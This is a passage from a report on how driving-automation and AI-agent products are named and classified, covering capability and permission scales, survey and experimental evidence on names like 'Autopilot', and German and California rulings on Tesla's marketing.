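Two self-driving cars can therefore both have Level 5 automation but differ greatly in autonomy, if one always responds to the same information in the same way while the other learns from its trips and exchanges data with other machines. Simmler and Frischknecht argue that the two scales raise different problems for whoever is responsible, because more automation leaves people with less control and more autonomy makes it harder for them to explain what the machine did.

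Their "technical autonomy" mostly describes how unpredictable and opaque a machine is, which overlaps with deciding for itself but isn't the same. They list a deliberately programmed chance factor as typical of Level 3, so a program that picks raffle winners at random could outrank a route planner that compares thousands of options and always returns the same answer.

Many AI agents also fit the scale poorly. The scale uses four yes-or-no properties: opacity, unpredictability, learning and openness to outside data. These can combine in 16 ways, but the five levels cover only five. For example, an agent might search the web but keep no memory between jobs and use a language model that stays fixed after training. Such an agent is opaque, unpredictable and open, but it doesn't learn from experience. Level 5 requires learning and Level 3 requires a closed system, so the agent has no level. Simmler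 and Frischknecht acknowledge that treating the properties as yes-or-no is a simplification and say that others can extend the scheme.

Zheng and colleagues instead separate capability, what an agent can do, from permission, what its owner allows. Capability runs from C1, a model that recognizes patterns when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5. Reviewers at ExxonMobil first assess the capability level, which sets an upper limit on permission. They then lower the permission level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

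Two systems in use at the company show the effect. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out the whole repair (C4), but a badly run repair could corrupt other databases, so it operates at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions. The other answers engineers' questions about oil field equipment. It could carry out tasks that people define (C3), but it is only allowed to give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

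The pairs "C4/A3" and "C3/A2" show that the owner is deliberately holding a system back, which no single number could do. The company could reduce the first system to A2 without reassessing its abilities.

But each scale still combines several things. The permission levels cover how closely people supervise, how large the task is and whether anyone can reverse the result. A higher level doesn't always mean more permission, because an A1 agent may carry out a small task when a person calls it, while an A2 agent may only make recommendations.

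### Naming the person's duty

The last approach describes the driver's role instead of the machine's. Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance technology to carmakers, uses phrases such as "eyes-on" and "hands-off". With an "eyes-on, hands-off" system, drivers may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. J3016's Level 2 and BASt's "assisted" lack this useful distinction, since each covers both hands-on and hands-off systems.

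BASt pairs its three modes with three roles. Shi, in *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*, calls the person a "driver" in assisted mode, a "user" in automated mode and a "passenger" in autonomous mode. "Driver" and "passenger" work well because people already know what they mean. "User" conveys almost nothing, although it is the role people most need explained. When the system requests a takeover, the user should assess the traffic before switching the system off. International rules allow at least ten seconds for this.

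Shi also argues that public messages should explain what to do and avoid dwelling on misuse. A headline about many drivers treating assistance systems as self-driving may make this seem normal and so encourage it. Shi bases this on general research into social norms, including studies of phone use at the wheel, and not on a comparison of labels. The argument is more convincing for publicity campaigns than for instructions, because telling Level 3 users not to fall asleep doesn't imply that most of them do.

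According to Shi, a round table at Germany's transport ministry adopted BASt's wording, and the car safety program Euro NCAP and the motoring association ADAC use it.

For AI software, Zheng and colleagues informally name their five permission levels after the person's role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". "Eyes on" is clear enough, because people supervise at that level. "Mind on" is easy to misread as requiring constant attention, but at that level people set the goals and limits in advance and then stop watching the individual steps.

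Feng, McDonald and Zhang's user roles, from operator to observer, also describe what the human does. But for agents, a plain sentence about what the person does often works better than any role name, because readers can't tell from "approver" what the person approves.

### One advertisement in four styles

Imagine a company that advertises its invoice software as "a fully autonomous Level 4 accountant". The software reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments, but only in dollars. It could send the payments by itself, but its settings make it wait until a bookkeeper approves each one. Each approach would lead to a different description:

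| Approach | Rewritten description |
|---|---|
| Name the task | Bookkeeper support software that automates invoice matching and payment entry, for invoices in dollars |
| One word for each class | Assisted bookkeeping |
| Separate scales | Able to match invoices and send payments alone; allowed to send a payment only after a bookkeeper approves it |
| Name the duty | You check and approve every payment |

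All four wordings are more accurate than the advertisement, but they leave out different things. Only the first mentions dollars, which a firm with foreign suppliers would need to know about. Only the third covers what could happen if somebody changed a setting. The fourth has the clearest instruction for the bookkeeper but omits what the software is for.

"Assisted bookkeeping" is the shortest wording, and the choice of "assisted" depends heavily on whose vocabulary the company borrows. The word follows BASt's usage, because a person remains responsible throughout. By analogy with the AMA's categories, the same software would be "autonomous, Level I", since it reaches its own conclusion about each invoice and a person accepts or rejects it. In EASA's terms it would probably be "human-AI cooperation", because the software makes the payment once the person has decided. None of these bodies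 wrote its terms for bookkeeping, but a company that wanted an impressive word could call its software "autonomous" and cite the AMA.

### How well the labels work

| Approach | Tells a stranger what to do? | Can an outsider check it? | Resists misuse in advertising? | Usable in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the task | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| One word for each class | Only after explanation | Depends on the definition | Poorly | Yes, with definitions |
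| Separate scales | Only the permission scale | Permission yes, the rest with difficulty | Partly | With difficulty |
| Name the duty | Yes | Yes, against the instructions | Fairly well | Yes, for the person's duties |

An outsider can see which tasks invoice software performs by watching it run. A reviewer can also check the AMA's categories fairly easily by looking at whether the software produces a score or a recommendation. Simmler and Frischknecht's scale is harder to check. Two different outputs from the same input show that a system is unpredictable, but a thousand identical outputs don't prove that the next one will match. A permission level is often visible in the product's settings, but finding a capability level requires testing.

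Advertisers can exploit all four approaches by quoting selectively. A seller with a C4/A2 product will want to print only "C4". "Hands-off" sounds much more attractive than "eyes-on", so an advertisement may feature the first and put the second in small type. Requiring the two phrases to appear together, in the same size, would help. The best argument for naming the duty is that "you approve every payment" is harder to turn into a boast.

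The most useful terms for lawmakers have a published definition and a clear boundary. "Automated driving system" has both, even if it works less well in conversation, and BASt developed its modes to accompany German legislation on "automated" and "autonomous" driving. A statute that used Simmler and Frischknecht's two scales would have to deal with 25 combinations. Lawmakers could avoid this by using a different scale for each purpose, such as a scale of permission for rules about supervision and a scale of unpredictability for rules about record keeping.

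A label that states only the user's duty leaves out the manufacturer's duties, which a law also needs to cover. It can also shift blame unfairly. A company could write "you check every action" on an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour, and then hold the customer responsible for an error that no human could have caught. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and duty labels need the same check.

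### Objections to changing the words

Two numbers are harder to remember than one, and people in a hurry will probably repeat only the larger. This is a strong objection to printing "C4/A3" on product packaging, but a weak one to using it inside a company, where Zheng and colleagues intend it for legal, risk and engineering staff who review systems together. The public label can be simpler than the internal record. A bookkeeper needs to know only what to approve, while the firm's security officer should also know what the software could do if someone removed the restriction.

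New terms such as "assisted" and "advanced automation" may also drift in meaning, as "autonomous" did. "Advanced" is especially vulnerable, since almost any company would apply it to its own product. The AMA's experience suggests that drift is manageable when an organization controls the vocabulary. Its panel decides which codes to accept, hears from applicants, and can revise a definition that causes confusion. No one has similar authority over how the software industry uses "agent" or "autonomous". A plain description of the task or the duty should keep its meaning better, because it uses ordinary words that don't need an organization to maintain their definitions.

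The objection to "assistive" is more serious, because the word can be accurate and still mislead. It describes the software's formal role, but people may follow the software's advice without checking it. If a program recommends which loan applications to reject and a busy employee accepts every recommendation, the program in practice decides who gets a loan. It would still be at Level 1, the lowest level, on Simmler and Frischknecht's automation scale.

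"Assisted" can also hide extra work, because it suggests that the driver's job has become easier. Shi points out that supervising and correcting a driver assistance system adds to the driver's usual responsibilities.

The oil field system shows how difficult this is even for a careful owner. Zheng and colleagues restrict it to advice so that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, and they warn that advice can indirectly make people's decisions worse. But they also report that nobody can check its outputs against an external source of truth. The engineers handle about 20,000 field reports a year, or roughly 80 per working day. They can draw on their expertise, and the system runs automatic checks, but the label "advisory" doesn't show how often anyone disagrees with the advice.

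One remedy is to base the requirements on how much people rely on a tool, whatever its name. EASA proposes that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organization may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. Under that rule, calling the loan program "assistive" would not reduce the scrutiny its owner faces. The owner would have to show that employees really check the recommendations, for instance by recording how often they overrule them and whether they catch errors that a tester has planted.

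## How buyers and users read the labels

A product's name can influence what people expect before they try it, what they believe after training or use, and how they behave while using it. Research on cars covers expectations well, later beliefs less well and behavior least. A name may affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, a driver may think "Autopilot" sounds very capable and still keep both hands on the wheel.

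### First impressions of product names

In late 2018, interviewers phoned 2,005 US drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by car insurers. As Teoh reported in *What's in a name?* (2020), they asked each driver about two product names, picked at random from five that all belonged to Level 2 systems. For each name, they asked which activities would be safe while the system was on. They didn't name the carmakers or describe the systems.

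Teoh (2019), in *Driving Automation Research Program*, gives the percentage of drivers who considered each activity safe:

| Activity | Autopilot | ProPilot Assist | Super Cruise | Driving Assistant Plus | Traffic Jam Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a passenger | 68 | 60 | 64 | 65 | 61 |
| Adjusting the stereo | 58 | 55 | 54 | 54 | 50 |
| Hands off the wheel | 48 | 33 | 27 | 27 | 21 |
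| Foot not near the pedals | 37 | 30 | 37 | 25 | 25 |
| Looking at scenery | 36 | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Talking on a cellphone | 34 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 22 |
| Texting | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Reading | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Watching a video | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Using a laptop or tablet | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Taking a nap | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Autopilot" has the highest figure in every row, tied with "Super Cruise" on the pedals. About 800 people answered for each name, so chance would rarely move a figure near 50 percent by more than three or four points. The 15-point gap on taking hands off the wheel is much larger. The answers about naps come from far fewer people, roughly 48 for "Autopilot" and 24 for each of the others.

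The figures also reflect how cautious people are in general. Only 60 to 68 percent thought it safe even to talk with a passenger.

A name can also lead people to underestimate a system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). It monitors the driver's gaze instead. Yet only 27 percent of those who heard the name thought letting go was safe.

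Tesla objected that the survey did not represent its owners or anyone with experience of Autopilot, and added that anyone opposed to the name "Autopilot" should presumably also oppose "automobile". The IIHS answered that it had wanted to know what the names suggest to the general public (Sumagaysay, 2019, *Tesla Autopilot misleading, overestimated more than similar technology*). Both points are fair. At most a fifth of the respondents had any given crash-avoidance technology in their cars, and Teoh notes that perceptions do not predict behavior. But people who have never used a system are also the most likely to be shopping for their first one.

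Milder names also cause problems. In an online survey reported in *What's in a Name* (Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues, 2017), people associated "Cruise" with lower levels of automation but were unsure whether "Assist" meant that the system assists the driver or the reverse. In Teoh's survey, the two names containing "Assist" were 12 points apart on the question about taking hands off the wheel. "ProPilot Assist" also contains the word "pilot", which may explain some of the gap.

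Nees (2018), in *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, asked an online sample of drivers to rate who is responsible under each of 13 terms, from 1 (entirely the human) to 7 (entirely the vehicle), with separate ratings for steering, speed and monitoring the road. The separate ratings matter at Level 2, where the driver still has to monitor the road. Several terms implied something different from their technical definitions or from what the systems could do, and "Autopilot" suggested more automation than the brand names of comparable systems. Nees calls the findings exploratory.

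In all of these surveys, the effect of a name's wording is hard to separate from the effect of what respondents had already heard about the product. By 2018 "Autopilot" was famous, and a driver who had seen videos of people dozing in Teslas would remember them even if the interviewer didn't mention Tesla.

### What "(Supervised)" adds

In March 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 for the UK's Department for Transport. Respondents came from an online panel that anyone can join, and Ipsos weighted the answers to match the population. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports how attentive respondents thought a driver must be when using each of five driver assistance systems, all of which require full attention.

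| Name | None | Some: be ready to take over | Full | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

Tesla has sold the same family of features with and without the word "Supervised". The word cut the share of people who thought no attention was necessary from 12 to 4 percent, but it raised the share of correct answers by only three percentage points. Most of the people it influenced seem to have moved from the worst error to a milder one, expecting to be on standby, as at Level 3. The same respondents rated both names, so they could notice the difference, and the word might have even less effect on a buyer who sees only one.

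"BlueCruise" produced the fewest wrong answers and the fewest right ones, because nearly half of the respondents didn't know. A vague name avoids misleading drivers, but they still have to learn from another source what they are responsible for.

### General terms and the SAE levels

"Autonomous" seems to puzzle people more than "self-driving". In a survey of 963 Michigan residents, Kassens-Noor, Wilson and colleagues found that "autonomous" drew many more uncertain responses, while "self-driving" drew more concerns. In the British results, 20 percent didn't know how much attention "an autonomous car" needs, compared with 12 percent for "a self-driving car".

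Respondents did no better with the vocabulary that engineers prefer. Ipsos counted 48 percent of answers as correct for "a car that has automated driving", compared with 57 percent for "a self-driving car", the phrase SAE International advises against. For both phrases, the most common mistake was to think that the driver must pay full attention.

These percentages depend on which answers the researchers counted as correct. Ipsos accepted both "no attention" and "some attention", even for "a driverless car", which 35 percent thought needed somebody ready to take over. A 2021 survey by J.D. Power, a market research company, asked people to pick one of seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and accepted only those that matched Levels 4 and 5. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion piece, called this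 a "nonsense question", saying the researchers had misunderstood J3016's terms. Surveys can show that the public's answers vary, but they are a poor measure of how many people are wrong when experts disagree about what a phrase means.

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, avoided some of this trouble by asking drivers what they would do. In July 2018 they gave 292 drivers, whose average age was over 60, a term and a definition for each of six kinds of automation. 111 drivers read the SAE terms and definitions, and the other 181 read simpler ones the researchers had written. For each kind, the drivers ticked which of four jobs they would still do: controlling speed, steering, monitoring the surroundings and responding in an emergency. Each correct choice earned a point.

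The average score was 2.77 out of 4. Someone who ticked boxes at random would average 2, so the drivers understood the levels only moderately well even with a definition in front of them. They scored highest on the levels where either the person or the machine does nearly everything. The simpler wording raised scores for some levels and lowered them for others. "Conditional Self-Driving", the proposed replacement for Level 4, scored 1.62, which is worse than guessing and significantly worse than SAE's "High Driving Automation". The definition said that the technology does all the driving under limited conditions, and some people may have ticked the tasks they expected to do themselves outside those conditions.

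This study also comes close to testing a name by itself. Three successive groups read the same definition of a car that drives itself for the whole trip, but under different names:

| Name | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Driverless | 3.06 |
| Full-Time Self-Driving | 2.90 |
| Autonomous Driving | 2.43 |

The low score for "Autonomous Driving" is only a hint that the word "autonomous" confused people, because the groups evidently differed in ways other than the wording they read. The first and third groups read an identical name and definition for "Driver Assistance", yet they scored 3.23 and 3.60. That gap is smaller than the one for "Autonomous Driving", but the wording can't explain any of it.

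Drivers who have been told what the levels mean often prefer a middle level to the highest. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) draws on yearly surveys of about 2,000 people, who first watched a video explaining Levels 0 to 5. Asked which level they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier, drivers chose Levels 2 and 3 most often, at 20 to 26 percent each. Trust was highest for Level 2 and grew over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

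This is some evidence against the worry that buyers treat a higher number as a better product, but it is limited because the survey left out drivers who still reported little understanding after the video. Shoppers who see "Level 4" in an advertisement usually haven't watched such a video. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey in 17 countries, acknowledges that its respondents may not have known how Level 3 differs from driver assistance, and that their answers may therefore express a general attitude toward new technology.

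### Beliefs after training and driving

Studies can use invented names to keep a real product's reputation from affecting how drivers read the label. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a car with a Level 2 system. The test car was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, and the researchers covered its logos. All the drivers learned to use the same system from a booklet, a video or a live demonstration, but half were taught that it was called "DriveAssist" and half that it was called "AutonoDrive".

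Both versions gave the same safety information and contained nothing false, but they emphasized different things. In the DriveAssist video, the narrator spoke in a neutral tone and the driver kept her hands on her lap near the wheel. The AutonoDrive narrator was more energetic but hurried through the limitations in a flat voice, and the driver smiled with her hands behind her head.

After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the other group in what the car could do in 7 of 18 ordinary driving situations and in all 8 situations that might lead to a collision, such as a car in the next lane moving over. A driver can therefore know the rule and still overestimate the car, which makes the rule easier to neglect.

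The drivers then used the system for about 31 miles of highway and answered many of the same questions again. This time the groups differed significantly in only three of the eight collision situations. The AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly, but the DriveAssist group had become more confident. For example, the share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27 to 62 percent.

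Some differences persisted after the drive, when 84 percent of the DriveAssist group correctly said that the system does not respond to vehicles at its sides, compared with 44 percent of the AutonoDrive group. People could also be misled by a name they recognized as exaggerated, since 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was.

Drivers who spend an uneventful half hour on a quiet highway learn that the system works, but little about where it fails. Singer and Jenness contrast their result with a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read a correct description of adaptive cruise control, an incomplete one that left out its problems, or an overly negative one. After three drives over six weeks, the groups' beliefs about the system had become more accurate. People who had read the incomplete description ended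 up trusting the system least. In a later road study with 15 drivers, Beggiato and colleagues found that people tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered. Drivers seem to correct a false belief mainly when they experience something that contradicts it.

The same problem seems to appear in the larger British survey. Half of the people who had driven a car with some driver assistance feature gave a wrong answer about the attention "Autopilot" needs, compared with 34 percent of those who hadn't. Among people who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 62 percent were wrong.

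But experienced drivers were less often wrong about "a self-driving car" (31 percent compared with 37 percent). The usual error on that question is to think the car requires more attention than Ipsos's answer key says. People with experience seem to expect to pay less attention, which improves their score on this question but lowers it on the other. The survey can't show that experience causes this, because people who like the technology are also more likely to buy it.

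### What people do at the wheel

Singer and Jenness also filmed the drivers. The AutonoDrive group had both hands away from the wheel 88 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the DriveAssist group, and their feet away from the pedals 70 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent. This is the best evidence that presentation affects behavior, but the behavior was not misuse, because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and both groups had been told this in training. The figures show that the AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the system, but not that it drove less safely.

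The experiment also tested safety more directly, with a sudden handover. Near the end of the highway, the system switched itself off without notice, sounded an alert and flashed a red light. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the experiment, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), lists as a key finding that the AutonoDrive group was more likely to take more than five seconds to respond (23 percent against 6 percent, according to the full report). But the researchers had chosen a four-second threshold in advance, and at that threshold the two groups did not differ significantly. A researcher in the passenger seat also told drivers who were slow to respond to take the wheel, and some may have been waiting for that instruction. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the AutonoDrive presentation slowed drivers' responses.

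According to Singer and Jenness, a 2018 German driving-simulator study by Körber and colleagues found clearer effects. The researchers gave people an introduction to a Level 3 system that either promoted or lowered trust in it. Those given the trust-promoting version looked away from the road more, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. The study varied the whole introduction, of which a name would be only a small part.

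Drivers can also trust a system too little. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) describes people's first drives in a Level 3 car already on the market, in ordinary traffic. Nine participants felt they had to keep watching the system, although its purpose is to let them stop, and four found it as tiring as driving. Five worried about confusing the car's Level 2 and Level 3 modes. Novakazi and colleagues (2025) note that other studies have found the same confusion in cars with several levels. Drivers are often unsure which mode is active, and a clearer product name can't help because the name is the same in every mode.

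### Whether something other than the name explains the results

Names come with advertising, displays, warnings and a particular kind of customer, and any of these might matter more. A 2022 survey of regular users allows a rough test. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) covers about 600 owners, roughly 200 for each of three systems, and reports how many were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The last column repeats Teoh's figures for members of the public who knew only the name:

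| System | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving | Public who thought hands off the wheel was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 53% | 27% |
| Autopilot | 42% | 48% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 12% | 33% |

The systems rank in a different order in the two columns, which suggests that the name is not the main influence on how users treat them. The public expected less of "Super Cruise" than of "ProPILOT Assist", yet Super Cruise users were more than four times as likely as ProPILOT Assist users to treat the car as self-driving. The comparison is loose because the questions differ. With 200 owners per system, the 11-point gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot could partly be chance, but the gap between Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist is too large for chance to explain.

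The IIHS suggests several causes. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel nearly all the time. Television commercials showed Super Cruise drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT Assist owners included about equal numbers of men and women. The IIHS also thinks the names "Autopilot" and "ProPILOT Assist" contributed, but its survey can't separate the effect of the names from the other causes.

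Dashboard displays also affect what drivers understand. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and said what its driver assistance was doing. Half had first received a short explanation of the dashboard icons. Most of the others could not tell when lane centering had stopped working, while many in the trained group could. But most people in both groups did not understand what was happening when the car had not yet detected a vehicle ahead. A driver may have to brake in that situation, and a product name cannot show when it occurs.

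Teoh changed only the name, but used real names, whose reputations could have affected the answers. Singer and Jenness avoided that problem by inventing names, but they changed the tone, pictures and emphasis along with the name, so their experiment can't settle the question either.

On this evidence, a name affects what people expect of a product when they know little else about it. Once they own the product, its design and their daily experience of it probably matter more. Names still deserve attention because they are easy to change and reach people who never open the manual, including passengers and anyone who borrows the car.

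### What carries over to AI software

None of these studies directly tests whether people trust the same program more when its maker calls it an "agent" rather than an "assistant". To find out, researchers would have to keep the software the same and change only the word. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, for instance, varied the agent's need for approval, not its name.

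*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants read three short stories about AI that helps with planning, parking and steering. The stories were identical except that one group read "trustworthy" where the other read "reliable". Participants then rated, among other things, how far the AI was to blame and how confident they would be while driving. Each group had read a definition of its word, attributed to AI experts, so any difference between the groups might come from the definition rather than the word. Both words are positive, and neither indicates how much of the work is left to the user, as "assistant" or "autonomous" might.

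A better test for AI agents would measure behavior. Researchers could give office workers the same invoice program under one of three names ("assistant", "agent" or "autonomous agent"), plant a wrong bank account number in one payment, and compare the share of workers in each group who catch it. If two labels differed as much as "Autopilot" and "ProPilot Assist" did on taking hands off the wheel (48 and 33 percent), about 165 people per label would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

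Until someone runs such a test, the car research best supports two inferences about software. Names probably shape first expectations, because a person who knows nothing else about a product has little but the name to go on. Trouble-free use probably also makes people overconfident about problems they haven't met. A bookkeeper who has approved two hundred of a program's payments, all correct, has learned as little about its rare errors as Singer and Jenness's drivers learned about tight curves. Anthropic's data on Claude Code fit this only partly, since experienced users checked fewer actions in advance but interrupted the agent more often.

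The effects are unlikely to be the same size for AI systems as for cars. Every licensed driver knows what driving involves and can roughly picture a car doing part of it. People share no such picture of "agentic" work, so the label might mislead them more, or it might mean so little that they ignore it, as many did with "BlueCruise". Using software can also correct a first impression quickly. A coding agent that asks permission before each command reminds its user who is in charge far more often than a car's name does, at least until the user turns off the prompts.

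The car surveys questioned drivers and members of the public, so they give no direct evidence of how a company's purchasing department reads "autonomous" in a software brochure. A company can run a trial, inspect the permission settings and write the supervision it expects into the contract, which should weaken the effect of a name. But somebody has to choose which few products get a trial, and that person may have only the brochures. The buyer is also often not the user. A manager may buy an "autonomous" program and cut the time set aside for checking its work, while the employee who has to do the checking never saw the label.

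Consultancies sometimes publish estimates of how many "AI agents" are older products with a new name. These estimates deserve caution because a firm that sells advice on choosing software benefits when buyers worry about choosing badly. The count also depends on how the firm defines an agent. A product that carries out a fixed series of steps without supervision might count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process.

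## How regulators and courts have judged product names

Tesla tells drivers in its manuals that Autopilot needs their constant supervision. But the name suggests otherwise to many people, and nearly half of the drivers in Teoh's survey thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. Since 2016, authorities in several countries have had to decide whether a name can mislead when the manual is accurate.

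Most of these cases raise two legal questions. The first is what the words convey to an ordinary buyer, whatever the seller or an engineer means by them. The second is whether an explanation can correct a wrong impression, and how close to the name it must appear. Tesla has put explanations in its manuals, on its website and eventually in the name itself, as in "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

### Germany and "Autopilot"

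In October 2016 Germany's motor vehicle authority, the KBA, wrote to Tesla asking it to stop using "Autopilot" in its advertising. According to DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016), the KBA called the term misleading and wanted to prevent "misunderstandings and false expectations". It also wrote to tell Tesla owners that the feature only assisted the driver and required the driver's full attention at all times.

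The letters followed two fatal crashes in other countries. A Tesla had also hit a tourist bus in northern Germany, leaving the Tesla's driver with light injuries. The driver said Autopilot had been on, and Tesla said the system had worked properly and had nothing to do with the accident. These crashes gave the KBA a reason to worry about safety, but they don't show what the drivers had understood the name "Autopilot" to mean.

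Electrek's *Tesla is being pressured by Germany and California DMV* (2016) quotes Tesla defending the name "Autopilot" on the grounds that aerospace has used the term for decades to mean a support system that a human pilot directly supervises. That is a fair description of aircraft autopilots, but pilots are trained to use them, and most car buyers have only a vague idea of what they do. Tesla also said that, as far as it knew, none of its German customers had misunderstood the term. This is weak evidence, because drivers who overestimate a system have no reason to complain until something goes wrong.

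The KBA had only made a request, and Tesla kept the name. The Wettbewerbszentrale, a self-regulatory body that enforces German law against unfair competition, sued Tesla, and a regional court in Munich ruled against the company in the summer of 2020. *German court calls Tesla Autopilot claims misleading* reports that the judges compared the impression Tesla's wording gave the average consumer with what the cars could do. They found that "Autopilot" and other phrases in the advertising could make people believe the cars were "technically able to drive completely autonomously", and they prohibited Tesla from repeating the claims in Germany.

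Tesla appealed and kept using the name during the appeal, according to the trade paper Automobilwoche. In October 2021 a higher court in Munich decided in Tesla's favor. *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany* (Loveday, 2022) reports that the company could keep "Autopilot" because anyone who visits its website can learn that the cars are not fully autonomous. Tesla did have to change some other wording, such as replacing "coming soon" with an expected date when advertising a future feature. Loveday's account is third-hand, from a Tesla news site that relied on a German one, so the court's reasoning is less certain than the outcome.

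If the account is right, the higher court gave much more weight to what a buyer can find out before buying. That is reasonable for someone spending tens of thousands of euros, who will probably read the website, but it gives less protection to a friend who borrows the car and knows only its name.

### The California decision

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and car dealers, so it can suspend their licenses for misleading advertising. It began investigating Tesla in 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla made the claims, and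 still could not in December 2025.

Tesla tried unsuccessfully to have the case dismissed. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers argued that the statements could not mislead anyone because Tesla had told buyers in numerous disclosures to supervise the car (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, took evidence for five days in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision that November.

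Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla's marketing, gives the most detailed account of the judge's reasoning in *FSD false advertising case*. The judge treated the two names differently. She found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, which implies that a reasonable buyer should have assumed that an expensive feature did not do what its name described.

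"Autopilot" was a harder case because the word has an accurate meaning. Although the judge did not find the name "unambiguously false", she found that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention. She placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some deniability. By this reasoning, a company can't defend an ambiguous name just by pointing to its accurate meaning.

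Tesla also said that the sentence about trips with "no action required" described its future plans. The judge rejected this argument because the sentence was in the present tense. She noted that Tesla's marketing suggested that only "legal reasons" kept its cars from being fully autonomous.

The judge considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, even the poll by Tesla's own expert found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Electrek gives this figure in a commentary without the poll's questions, so it is hard to say how serious the confusion was.

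Tesla responded to the decision by saying that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* reports that the judge had already held that the DMV doesn't need evidence that an advertisement has deceived or harmed anybody, because it may "act affirmatively to prevent deceptive advertising". This rule makes sense for an agency responsible for road safety, since the first clear proof of a misunderstanding might be a crash.

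The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she thought it was unreasonable to expect the company to change the name without that threat. She decided against making Tesla repay customers, because the case had not established how much they had lost.

On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license and gave the company 60 days to act on the term "autopilot". If Tesla did nothing, the DMV would suspend its dealer license for 30 days. In principle, Tesla could also have kept the name by shipping software that made the cars autonomous, because the DMV objected to the mismatch between the name and what the cars could do.

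The 60-day condition did not cover "Full Self-Driving". Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted that this made the driver's duty clear. The judge had noted the name changes but said that requiring Tesla to clarify further that its cars do not drive themselves would not be a great burden.

### Compliance and lawsuits

On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would keep its licenses. Tesla renamed the feature "Traffic Aware Cruise Control", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). The new name describes the task, much as SAE International recommends. Tesla also began to use "(Supervised)" consistently, a term it had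 introduced more than two years earlier but often left out.

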